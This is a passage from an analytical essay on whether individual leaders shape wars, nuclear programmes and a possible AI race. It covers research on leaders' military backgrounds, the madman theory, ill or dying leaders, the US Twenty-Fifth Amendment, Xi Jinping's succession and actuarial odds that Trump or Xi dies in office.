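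The two effects point in opposite directions, and neither is firmly established. An earlier study of natural deaths by the same researchers also failed to detect an effect on conflict. Assassinations can themselves provoke revenge or a crackdown, so the comparison measures the effect of killing a leader, which may differ from the effect of a leader retiring.

### Soldiers and rebels

To learn which kinds of leader start wars, Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, studied the early lives of more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. They counted how often each leader started a "militarised dispute", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, though most such disputes never become wars.

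| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

Military service without combat raises the risk that a leader will start a dispute by 55 per cent, and a rebel past raises it by 58 per cent. Horowitz and Stam argue that soldiers who never fought are comfortable with force but have not learned how much harm it does. Most rebellions fail, so rebels who went on to lead a country have reason to think that gambles succeed. Combat seems to have a different effect in extreme autocracies, where combat veterans were more likely than other leaders to start disputes.

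A country that expects conflict may choose a former officer to lead it, so former officers could be in office during more disputes without having caused them. To test this, Horowitz and Stam looked only at leaders who took office by the normal rules after a predecessor died of natural causes. Among these leaders, the odds of starting a dispute were nearly three times as high for those who had served in the military without seeing combat as for those who had never served.

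That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because nobody chose when these successors took over. But somebody did choose them as deputies or heirs, perhaps with the country's enemies in mind. Combat veterans in this smaller group also had nearly twice the odds of leaders who had never served, though that result was borderline. Military service of any kind may therefore matter more, and a lack of combat experience less, than the main results suggest.

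In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) combined many life experiences into a single index of how much risk a leader is likely to accept. In *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, a summary of the book, Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016) report that risk-prone leaders increase the likelihood of war more in autocracies than in democracies. They also link military service without combat to aggression, but note Jimmy Carter as an exception, because he had served that way on submarines and few people thought him an aggressive president.

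Reviewing the book in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, Serwer (2016) notes that older leaders took greater risks, especially in democracies, while education, childhood poverty and birth order had less effect. He found the evidence persuasive but questioned some of the data. In the list of wars the book relies on, Franjo Tudjman of Croatia is blamed for starting the Bosnian war, and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia largely escapes blame.

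Xi Jinping's official biography lists active military service from 1979 to 1982, when he was a secretary in the office of the Central Military Commission. He did not see combat, which puts him in one of the riskier groups. Donald Trump never served, but at 80 he is in a riskier age group. These facts are little help in predicting what either man will do, because even if 18 in 100 leaders in a riskier group start a dispute in a given year, compared with 12 in 100 other leaders, most leaders in both groups start none.

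### Who wants the bomb

The decision to build nuclear weapons resembles an AI race more than most border disputes do. It commits a country to years of expensive technical work, and leaders usually make it because they fear a rival.

Researchers had long found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argued that this research had missed a difference by treating all dictatorships alike. In a personalist regime, one ruler controls appointments and policy, and no party or army can overrule him. Such a ruler has an unusual reason to want nuclear weapons, because a strong army would protect him from invasion but its generals might overthrow him. A nuclear weapons programme relies on scientists, who are less likely to stage a coup. He also has few colleagues who could object to the cost.

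Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear programmes between 1946 and 2009. Personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4 per cent of their years on one list and 7 per cent on the other, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. The gap is partly due to personalist regimes that tried for decades and failed, such as Libya, whose unsuccessful pursuit from 1970 to 2003 is counted year by year. Way and Weeks also tested which regimes start programmes. In the simplest version of that test, personalist regimes had about two and a half times the risk of starting one that other regimes had. This figure is rough because the lists contain only 15 or 17 starts.

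A ruler who can start a nuclear weapons programme alone may be bad at finishing it. McDermott (2023, *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*) credits the political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan with this "personalist paradox". Personalist leaders tend to govern through weak bureaucracies and promote people for loyalty over competence, which makes large industrial projects hard to sustain. Stalin is an important exception, because he dominated a state that could still run enormous projects.

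Way and Weeks classed China as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin, who led it in the 1990s, although the same party ruled throughout. Leaders therefore partly shape the type of regime they run. Way and Weeks asked, among other things, whether high office depends on the leader's favour and whether the top party body simply approves the leader's decisions. Xi's China would probably score higher on both questions than Jiang's did.

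In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000 and found that former rebels were far more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that people who have fought for power or independence know how easily a government can fall and are reluctant to rely on an ally's protection. They estimate that a former rebel has about a 25 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, against 4 per cent for another leader in identical circumstances. These estimates apply before a leader has gone any years without a programme, and both fall as time passes.

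The list of leaders behind this result makes it hard to interpret. Of the 41 who pursued the bomb, 29 were former rebels, but 14 of those led France or Yugoslavia, where many politicians of that generation had resisted the German occupation. Six of the Yugoslavs held office in quick succession between 1982 and 1987, while one programme continued. If nearly everyone who could have led Yugoslavia had fought as a partisan, having a former rebel in office reflected the country's circumstances rather than which individual became leader.

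Fuhrmann and Horowitz anticipated some of this. Their result holds when they leave out French leaders, count each leader only once, or compare leaders only with others from the same country. The last test is the most persuasive because it removes lasting differences between countries. But it can't rule out that the same cause, such as a new threat, led a country both to turn to a former rebel as its leader and to seek nuclear weapons.

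They also imagine a former rebel leading West Germany in 1974 instead of Helmut Schmidt, and estimate that the chance of a bomb programme would have risen from 28 to 76 per cent. Schmidt's predecessor, Willy Brandt, was arguably a rebel, since he had worked against the Nazi government from exile. But Brandt's government signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

Other researchers have studied leaders' education and beliefs. Yukawa found that leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In *Leaders' NICs and nuclear choices*, a 2006 book chapter, Jacques Hymans argues that the decision to seek nuclear weapons depends on a leader's "national identity conception", an idea of what the nation stands for and how it ranks against others. The leaders most likely to choose the bomb are "oppositional nationalists",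 who see another country as an enemy and their own as at least its equal. They feel an urgent need for the bomb because they fear the other country, and their national pride makes them confident that their own can build it.

Hymans studied Argentina, Australia, France and India. The Australian case is close to a natural experiment, because Prime Minister Harold Holt disappeared while swimming in December 1967 and his successor, John Gorton, was much keener on a nuclear option. Gorton resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and backed a reactor that could have produced plutonium. But Australia signed the treaty in 1970 while he was in office, and the next prime minister shelved the reactor. Holt's death changed what the government wanted for about three years, but Australia never built a bomb.

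Four countries are too few to show how often such beliefs decide whether a country seeks the bomb. A leader who already wants the bomb also has a reason to talk about enemies and national greatness, so speeches may reflect a decision already made as much as the beliefs that led to it. Hymans's theory still offers a plausible source of the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and it suggests that a confident leader may be more inclined to race than one who is only frightened.

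### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. President Harry Truman had a real alternative. The government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the weapon in their report of 30 October. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

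The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the work, split 3 to 2 against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The military chiefs and the leading members of the congressional atomic energy committee wanted it. Truman asked three officials to advise him and met them on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the question, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. In a public statement that day, he told the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

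Truman's likely replacements would probably have done the same. Thomas Dewey, the Republican Truman narrowly beat in 1948, would have faced the same Soviet test, received the same military advice and led a party at least as suspicious of Moscow as Truman's. Vice-President Alben Barkley is not known to have shared Oppenheimer's view, and he would have had less authority than Truman to defy Congress.

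Henry Wallace might have chosen differently. He was vice-president until January 1945, and would have become president when Franklin Roosevelt died that April if the Democrats had not replaced him with Truman on the 1944 ticket. He wanted much friendlier relations with the Soviet Union. But to still be president in 1950, he would also have had to win the 1948 election, and when he ran that year for a small party he got 2.4 per cent of the vote. Party leaders and voters had therefore rejected the best-known politician who might have said no before the decision was made.

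The structural explanation therefore does well here, though Truman asked what the Russians could do and did not find out, before deciding, how they would respond if he proposed a ban. Soviet scientists had been studying hydrogen weapons since the late 1940s, so Stalin might well have refused a ban or cheated on it. On Greenstein's two questions, there is strong evidence that another president would have acted as Truman did, but nobody knows how much difference it would have made if Truman had refused to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

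### Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik

On 11 and 12 October 1986, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Iceland and came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons. According to the American notes of the last session, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all of them. Gorbachev said they could do it, and Secretary of State George Shultz urged them on.

The talks then failed because neither Reagan nor Gorbachev would give way on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield programme that barely existed. Reagan wanted to develop the shield, while Gorbachev insisted on confining tests of its space-based parts to laboratories for ten years. Reagan offered to share the finished technology, but Gorbachev doubted him, pointing out that the United States would not even share its dairy equipment.

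Reagan's most likely replacement was his vice-president, George H. W. Bush, who would have taken over in March 1981 if the gunman's bullet that stopped about an inch from Reagan's heart had killed him. Bush was a more conventional strategist, and when he became president in 1989 he began with a months-long review of policy towards Moscow. He later made large nuclear cuts, but it is hard to imagine him proposing to abolish nuclear weapons in a single afternoon. Walter Mondale, whom Reagan beat in 1984, had campaigned for a nuclear freeze and against the missile shield. He might have accepted Gorbachev's limit on testing the shield and got a smaller but more durable agreement.

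Few American politicians would have offered as much as Reagan did, but many would have given up the missile shield to get an agreement. Whether he made an agreement more likely overall therefore depends on whether he is compared with Bush or Mondale.

The case for a leader effect is stronger for Gorbachev. He told his colleagues before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union could not win another round of the arms race, and in 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to the American missile shield as a condition for removing medium-range missiles. That December, the two countries signed a treaty banning those missiles. His predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, had the same weak economy and expensive army but offered nothing comparable. When Chernenko died in March 1985, the other possible successors included Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, who were both much more orthodox and would have inherited the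 same problems.

In one weekend at Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. An agreement might still have failed, because carrying it out would have taken the consent of many people who thought abolition was a mistake. Two weeks after the summit, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, warned Reagan that eliminating ballistic missiles within ten years would be very risky. Margaret Thatcher flew to see Reagan in November to defend nuclear deterrence. The Senate would also have had to approve a treaty.

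### The madman theory

Reagan and Gorbachev needed to seem trustworthy, but other leaders have tried to seem irrational. The "madman theory" holds that it can be useful for a leader to have a reputation for being erratic, meaning that their choices vary widely even when the situation and the information are the same. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a rival who thinks the leader might do it anyway may give in.

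Around 1960, the nuclear strategists Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling explored the "madman theory", the idea that a leader can make threats more credible by seeming irrational. Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his memoirs that Nixon used the name himself and hoped to frighten North Vietnam into making peace. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert so that Soviet leaders would notice and put pressure on North Vietnam, their ally, but the war went on for years.

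In October 2024, Trump told the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board that he would not need to use force to stop a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because Xi respected him and knew he was crazy.

A threat works only if giving in is safer than refusing. Suppose a leader will attack with probability *p* if the rival refuses and *r* if the rival gives in. An attack would cost the rival *D*, and giving in would cost *V*. The rival expects to lose *pD* by refusing and *V* + *rD* by giving in, so it should give in only if

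(*p* − *r*) × *D* > *V*.

With invented numbers, and *V* equal to 30 per cent of *D*, the result depends on the kind of madness:

| How the leader seems | *p* | *r* | *p* − *r* | Rival's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 0% | 20 points | Refuse |
| Fanatical about this one issue | 50% | 5% | 45 points | Give in |
| Erratic about everything | 50% | 40% | 10 points | Refuse |

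The fanatic and the erratic leader make equally believable threats, but only the fanatic can convince the rival that giving in will bring safety.

Roseanne McManus, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) by comparing how others saw Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. She distinguished leaders who seem to have extreme goals from those who seem unable to weigh consequences, and madness about one issue from madness in general. She found that a reputation for extreme goals on the issue in dispute was the most useful.

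*Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) tested the madman theory statistically, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. That reputation made it harder to deter other states from starting disputes. Once a crisis had begun, it was sometimes harmful too, though it could help under certain conditions. The direction of cause is uncertain, since news reports may call a leader mad because that leader is already in many disputes.

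Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2020 that madman strategies usually fail because rivals miss the message, don't believe it, or doubt that concessions will satisfy the leader. Joshua Schwartz's survey experiments, published in 2023, gave more support to the theory that seeming mad helps a leader abroad. But they also found that people disapproved of their own leader seeming mad, and a threat is less convincing if the leader's own country might not support it.

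In an AI race, a leader might threaten to attack a rival's data centres unless the rival stopped training a new model. A reputation for rashness could make that threat more believable. The same reputation would also give the rival a reason to hide the work and finish it sooner, since stopping would leave it weaker against a leader who might attack anyway.

### Companies instead of ministries

The nuclear comparison is weakest on who starts the programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz knew of no country that had made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without a national leader's backing. Some scientists did act without permission. In 1969, for example, India's Atomic Energy Commission decided to build a small reactor without asking Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. But leaders generally made the decision to build a bomb. American companies began building advanced AI without a president's order,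 so a leader's rebel past or national pride can't explain why they started.

Halting AI development would also differ from halting a nuclear weapons programme. If Truman had refused to build the hydrogen bomb, no American company could have gone ahead, because a 1946 law had given the government a monopoly on atomic weapons. A president who wanted to halt the training of more powerful AI would need legal authority over several companies with customers, investors and lawyers. Reagan offered to give up weapons that belonged to his government and earned no revenue. AI models earn revenue for companies, so a similar offer today would cost businesses money even if they had no part in the negotiations.

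The research on war applies better to an AI race, since a company can't order an air strike on a rival's data centres or sign a treaty. The rest of the comparison would fit better if a government took control of AI development, as the United States did with atomic energy. A personalist ruler could then start or stop a programme almost alone, but would also have to manage it.

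## Illness, incapacity and succession

A leader who personally runs a national AI programme has to be well enough to do it. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, and both could still be in office when companies build the most advanced AI. The effect of an illness would depend on whether the leader kept making decisions, stayed in office without making them, or left office.

| Condition | Who makes the decisions | Likely effect on an AI race |
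|---|---|---|
| Impaired | The leader, with poorer judgement, energy or patience | Choices become rasher or more rigid, and colleagues may not realise that illness is the cause |
| Absent | Aides, relatives or ministers, in the leader's name | Existing programmes continue, but nobody has the authority to stop them or agree a deal |
| Replaced | A successor, or several people competing to become one | Policy may change a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who takes over |

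To measure the effect of an impairment, researchers have to compare a sick leader with the same leader in good health, which is even harder than comparing two different leaders. The study of European monarchs found that a ruler's ability mattered most where nobody could restrain him, so an impairment would probably do more harm in China than in the United States.

### Impaired but still deciding

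The political scientist Rose McDermott studied four sick presidents in *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making* (2008). She argues that illness can drain a leader's energy, weaken emotional control and make the leader plan less far ahead. Jerrold Post and Robert Robins argue in *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (1993) that leaders who expect to die soon may rush to finish their life's work. One of their examples is the Shah of Iran, who secretly had cancer while he was trying to modernise his country in the 1970s. But oil prices had quadrupled, which might have tempted a healthy ruler to hurry too. In an AI race, a dying leader might rush to build superintelligence or to sign a treaty.

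Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, was ill during the Suez crisis of 1956. A surgeon had damaged his bile duct in 1953, and Eden kept getting infections. On 5 October he had a fever of 41°C. He was also taking Drinamyl, a mixture of an amphetamine and a sedative. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal in July, and on 14 October French envoys proposed that Israel attack Egypt so that Britain and France could send troops and pretend to be separating the two sides. Eden agreed. The United States opposed the invasion and refused to support the pound, and Britain stopped fighting within a week of its first air raids.

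David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, argues in *In Sickness and in Power* (2008) that illness and drugs damaged Eden's judgement that October. Sceptics reply that Eden had wanted to get rid of Nasser for months and his government had been planning an invasion since July. France's prime minister, Guy Mollet, was not ill, and he chose the same plan. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer and a likely replacement for Eden, also wanted to use force. He met President Eisenhower in September and came home wrongly believing that the Americans would accept it. If healthy men made the same mistakes, Eden's illness may not explain much.

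The case that illness changed a leader's actions is stronger for Woodrow Wilson. In October 1919 a stroke paralysed the left side of his body while he was trying to persuade the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations. Many senators would accept the treaty only with reservations. Wilson told Democrats to reject that version, and in March 1920 it got 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two-thirds it needed. Twenty-three Democrats had voted against it, so it would have passed if seven of them had switched.

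The historian John Milton Cooper thinks the stroke was the main reason Wilson would not compromise. A month before it, Wilson had privately given a Democratic senator a list of reservations he could accept. In their 1956 psychological study of Wilson, Alexander and Juliette George put more weight on his personality, because he had been just as stubborn in a dispute while president of Princeton University. McDermott argues that illness exaggerated traits Wilson already had. His refusal mattered whatever its cause, because a Senate majority had voted for the treaty and only the president could complete its ratification.

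### Absent while others decide

Wilson was also absent from much of his government. He did not meet his cabinet again until April 1920. His secretary, Joseph Tumulty, drafted a veto of the law enforcing Prohibition, and the attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer, had thousands of suspected radicals arrested with little supervision from the president. Wilson's wife, Edith, decided which matters reached him, and historians disagree about how far she governed. She wrote that she never made a decision on public affairs herself and decided only what was important enough to show her husband, but those choices could easily have determined what the government did.

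Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years and was seriously ill for about the last seven. In March 1979 the Politburo refused to send troops to save Afghanistan's communist government. In December it reversed that decision after KGB chief Yuri Andropov, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko pressed for an invasion.

Some historians think Brezhnev was too weak to question the three men and followed their lead. Others think his own feelings were decisive, because he had received Afghanistan's president, Nur Muhammad Taraki, in Moscow only weeks before a rival had Taraki killed. Soviet leaders also feared that the rival would turn to the United States, a prospect that could have worried a healthy leader just as much.

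Brezhnev's illness may have affected what the Soviet government failed to do more than what it did. Factories kept producing weapons under plans that officials had already approved, and nobody below Brezhnev could easily cut the military budget or offer the United States a radically different deal. A slower economy and an ageing Politburo would have made change difficult anyway. Similarly, if a leader were absent during an AI race, companies and ministries could keep developing AI, but a slowdown would need someone with the authority to order it.

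When Brezhnev died in November 1982, Andropov succeeded him, and the war in Afghanistan went on. Andropov had helped to start the war, so he was unlikely to end it. He and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, were also soon too ill to govern properly. After three Soviet leaders had died within 28 months, Mikhail Gorbachev took over at 54 and changed much more.

### How the United States transfers power

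When Wilson fell ill, the Constitution provided for a vice-president to take over from a disabled president, but did not specify who should decide that the president was disabled. Vice-President Thomas Marshall was unwilling to take over from Wilson. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, established who decides. If a president dies or resigns, the vice-president becomes president immediately.

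Section 3 of the 25th Amendment lets a US president hand over power voluntarily. The president tells the leaders of both houses of Congress in writing that he cannot do the job, and the vice-president becomes acting president until the president writes again to take his powers back. Presidents have used this only for short medical procedures. Kamala Harris, for example, was acting president for 85 minutes in 2021 while Joe Biden had a colonoscopy.

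Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not step aside. The vice-president needs the agreement of a majority of the cabinet, which means eight of the 15 department heads. As the Heritage Foundation explains in its guide to the Constitution, Congress could by law give the cabinet's role to another body, but it has never done so. The process then works like this:

| Step | Deadline | Who has the president's powers |
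|---|---|---|
| The vice-president and a cabinet majority declare the president unable to do the job | None | The vice-president, immediately |
| The president declares that he is able to do it | None | The vice-president, on the usual reading, while the next deadline runs |
| The vice-president and a cabinet majority contradict him | Four days | The vice-president; if they miss the deadline, the president |
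| Congress meets, if it is not already in session | 48 hours | The vice-president |
| Congress votes | 21 days | The vice-president, if two-thirds of both houses agree; otherwise the president |

If every member voted, the vice-president would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to keep the president out of power, so 34 senators could restore him. The president would also regain his powers if Congress did not vote in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2021). This makes Section 4 of the amendment harder to use than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House before two-thirds of the Senate can remove a president.

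A president who loses under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment can try to return to office, unlike one who is impeached and convicted, whose removal is permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* notes that some of the amendment's framers thought he could declare himself recovered again and perhaps force another vote.

The deadlines allow up to 27 days after the president first objects. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that even trained lawyers often misread the procedure. In the meantime the vice-president could change export controls, order a cyberattack or negotiate with China. But Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt any promise from an acting president who might lose the vote a week later.

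### Why nobody has used Section 4

The people who would have to start the process have strong reasons not to. Cabinet secretaries owe their jobs to the president, who can dismiss them if he hears of the plan in time. A vice-president who tried and failed would still have to work under the president he had tried to displace, and even one who succeeded could look like a usurper.

Ronald Reagan was under anaesthetic for hours after a gunman shot him in March 1981, and White House lawyers had the papers ready to transfer his powers under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. His aides chose not to use them, partly to avoid alarming the public. If they would not use Section 4 of the amendment for an unconscious president, it is hard to imagine a cabinet using it for one who was tired, forgetful or unusually angry.

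The Twenty-Fifth Amendment does not define inability. Congress considered adding a definition, and the framers accepted that the process would depend on officials acting in good faith, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5*. Another report by the service explains that the framers did not intend the amendment as a way to remove an unpopular or unsuccessful president. The amendment also provides no way to start Section 4 if there is no vice-president, or if the president and vice-president are both incapacitated.

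Politicians have nonetheless called for Section 4 of the 25th Amendment to be used against presidents whose conduct alarmed them. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021, the House asked Vice-President Mike Pence to invoke it, and he refused. Adam Kinzinger, then a Republican congressman, had also called for its use. In *We Need to Talk About the 25th Amendment*, Kinzinger (2026) wrote that he was just as frightened now. He cited an AI-generated video that Trump had posted during a war with Iran, which appeared to show an attack on an Iranian oil island that had not happened. People can reasonably criticise the post, but it is not medical evidence, and Kinzinger acknowledges that he is not a doctor.

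### Who would replace Xi

China has an automatic successor only for the presidency, the least powerful of Xi's three posts. Under Article 84 of the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, the vice-president becomes president if the office falls vacant. Han Zheng had already retired from the party's top bodies when he became vice-president in 2023. He would not inherit Xi's control of the party or the army.

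The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee chooses the general secretary, who must be one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. The Central Committee also made Xi chairman of the Central Military Commission at the session that gave him his third term, as Xinhua's *Xi Jinping elected general secretary of CPC Central Committee* (2022) reported. Nobody takes over either post automatically. The party's charter makes the general secretary responsible for calling Politburo meetings but does not specify who should call them if he can't. The party has published no procedure like Section 4 of the US Twenty-Fifth Amendment for deciding that its leader is too ill to govern.

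In late 2026 Xi had no obvious successor. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) quotes the China specialist Xulio Ríos, who thinks Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang is worth watching. Ding is 64 and sits on the Standing Committee, but Ríos sees no conclusive sign that Xi is preparing him to take over.

Another possible candidate, Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining, fell on 24 November. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) said the authorities suspected him of severe violations of discipline and law but gave no details. The Shanghai post is a traditional route to the top leadership, and the current premier, Li Qiang, held it before Chen. According to ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), Chen was the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall in the current round of purges.

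Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, says some observers had thought Chen might succeed Xi. He argues that a dictator needs to arrange his succession but can't safely have an identifiable successor. In the Infobae report, researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly say that naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully predict or control. This could explain why Xi has not chosen anyone, but it does not show that he removed Chen for being a potential rival. The authorities may really have suspected Chen of corruption.

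The purges have also reduced the number of people who would choose a successor. In October 2022, 203 full members of the Central Committee attended the session that elected Xi, and 162 attended the session in October 2026. If Xi died, Zhang Shengmin would be the only active member left on the Central Military Commission. Zhang, a general known for his part in the anti-corruption campaign, joined the Politburo in October.

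The army could be important in a struggle for power, as it was after Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Within a month, Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had four of Mao's most radical allies arrested, with help from a senior marshal and the commander of the leaders' bodyguards. But Deng Xiaoping had displaced Hua by late 1978. The Lowy Institute's *China's looming succession crisis* notes that party infighting also brought down the next two leaders Deng chose.

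Power passed more peacefully in 2002 and 2012, but both times senior party figures had chosen the successor years earlier. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping’s Succession Dilemma* expects that Xi will avoid naming an heir that early and that the succession will be neither orderly nor predictable, though some of his policies will continue whoever wins. A struggle as long as the one after Mao could take up the whole period in which forecasters expect AI to surpass human researchers.

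### What happens when autocrats die

Most autocratic governments survive the death of their leader. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases, the regime was still in place through the following year, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. When dictators left office in other ways, the figure was 43 per cent.

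Coups were also rare. In Good Authority, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a dictator died in office (about five cases), compared with 32 per cent when dictators left in other ways. Large protests were less common too, and the pattern lasted at least five years.

Death looks more stabilising than it is when compared with other departures, because those include coups, civil wars and foreign invasions, which often aim to bring down the whole regime. Dictators who live long enough to die in office have also usually dealt with their most dangerous opponents. An expert on personalist rulers told Meduza (2023), a Russian news site, that after 20 years in power such rulers are most likely to leave office by dying, and that their regimes usually survive it. Xi will have led the party for 20 years in 2032.

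This evidence suggests that Communist Party rule would probably outlast Xi. *When Dictators Die* concludes that a dictator's death is unlikely to open the way to democracy. But a regime can survive while its policies change greatly. The party stayed in power after Mao died, yet it abandoned much of his economic policy. The Soviet Communist Party also stayed in power after Joseph Stalin died in March 1953. Stalin had encouraged his allies to keep fighting the Korean War, but within two weeks of his death his successors had decided to seek an end to it. The two sides signed an armistice in July. Stalin's death was not the only cause, because China and North Korea were exhausted by then and the United States was threatening to escalate.

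A new Chinese leader could keep the party in power while slowing the AI race or speeding it up. A leader who needed the army's support might fear that accepting inspections of data centres would make him look weak. A secure successor might be more willing to abandon an expensive programme that he had not started.

### Whether rivals take advantage

In October 1740 the Holy Roman Emperor Charles VI died and left his lands to his daughter, Maria Theresa. Within two months, Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded one of her richest provinces. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey called conflicts like this "death-watch wars", because rivals waited for a monarch to die and then tested the heir. In 1762, the death of Russia's empress saved Frederick from defeat.

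Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco found in *Attracting Trouble* (2001) that between 1918 and 1992, states were more likely to make military challenges against leaders who had recently taken office. They argued that challengers expect inexperienced leaders to make concessions. In *The Turnover Trap* (2007), Scott Wolford showed mathematically why both sides might take risks after a change of leader. The rival wants to find out how tough the new leader is, and the new leader has reason to fight early to discourage later challenges.

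Most of the new leaders in these studies did not replace someone who had died. The studies also can't easily rule out that a country changed its leader because it already expected trouble. Jones and Olken's small study of natural deaths avoids both problems, and it detected no change in armed conflict.

In an AI race, a rival could exploit a leader's death or incapacity without using force. It could speed up its own training while a new leader was busy appointing ministers, or try to steal a model from a company whose government was distracted. It might also delay a deal in the hope of better terms from the next leader. But it would first have to know that the leader had died or was incapacitated. North Korea took 34 hours to announce Kim Il-sung's death in 1994 and more than two days to announce Kim Jong-il's in 2011. Carnegie Endowment (2015) uses these cases to argue that even a totalitarian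 government can't hide a leader's death for weeks, because its officials need to know who is in charge.

### The chance that one leader dies

The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on death rates in the United States in 2023, gives a man of 80 a 5.6 per cent chance of dying within a year and a man of 73 a 2.9 per cent chance. Call these chances *a* and *b*. The chance that both men survive for *n* years is (1 − *a*)ⁿ(1 − *b*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them dies is

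1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ(1 − *b*)ⁿ.

This simple formula keeps *a* and *b* constant, although death rates rise with age. The last column below uses the official rate for each year of age instead, as do the columns for each man:

| Years | Man of 80 dies | Man of 73 dies | At least one dies (constant rates) | At least one dies (rising rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% | 16% | 17% |
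| 3 | 17% | 9% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 30% | 16% | 35% | 41% |

Trump has just over two years left in office. For average American men of Trump's and Xi's ages, the chance that at least one would die before his term ended is about one in six. This calculation assumes that neither man's death affects the other's chances, which would be wrong in a war. It also uses American death rates for Xi, though rates for Chinese men may differ.

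Average death rates may overstate the risk for both men, because national leaders have excellent doctors and people in poor health often leave politics before they reach the top. S. Jay Olshansky found in 2011 that 23 of the 34 US presidents who had died of natural causes had lived longer than expected for men of their age. If both men's yearly risk of death were half the average, the chance that at least one would die within five years would fall from 41 to about 23 per cent.

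But high office may itself be bad for health. In *Do heads of government age more quickly?* (2015), Andrew Olenski and colleagues compared elected leaders from 17 countries with runners-up who never served. After adjusting for life expectancy by age and sex, they found that the winners lived 2.7 fewer years. Leaders are also more likely than most people to be assassinated. Assassins have killed four US presidents, and a gunman wounded Trump in 2024.

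A leader is more likely to become incapacitated than to die, because people can live for years after a stroke or with dementia or a serious infection. Jennifer Manly and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 10 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over had dementia and another 22 per cent had milder cognitive impairment. These figures can't establish whether a particular leader is impaired, and politicians may have lower rates because they tend to be well educated. But they show how much illness a life table leaves out by counting only deaths. Wilson lived for more than four years after his stroke, Eden for 20 years after Suez, and Brezhnev for nearly three years after the invasion of Afghanistan.

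A leader can also conceal an illness much longer than his colleagues can conceal his death. The US president chooses his own doctor and decides how much of his medical record to publish, while China's government rarely discloses anything about its leaders' health. A leader's family, doctors and aides are the most likely to notice that he can no longer do the job, but they may lose influence if he leaves.

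## Advisers who control what the leader hears

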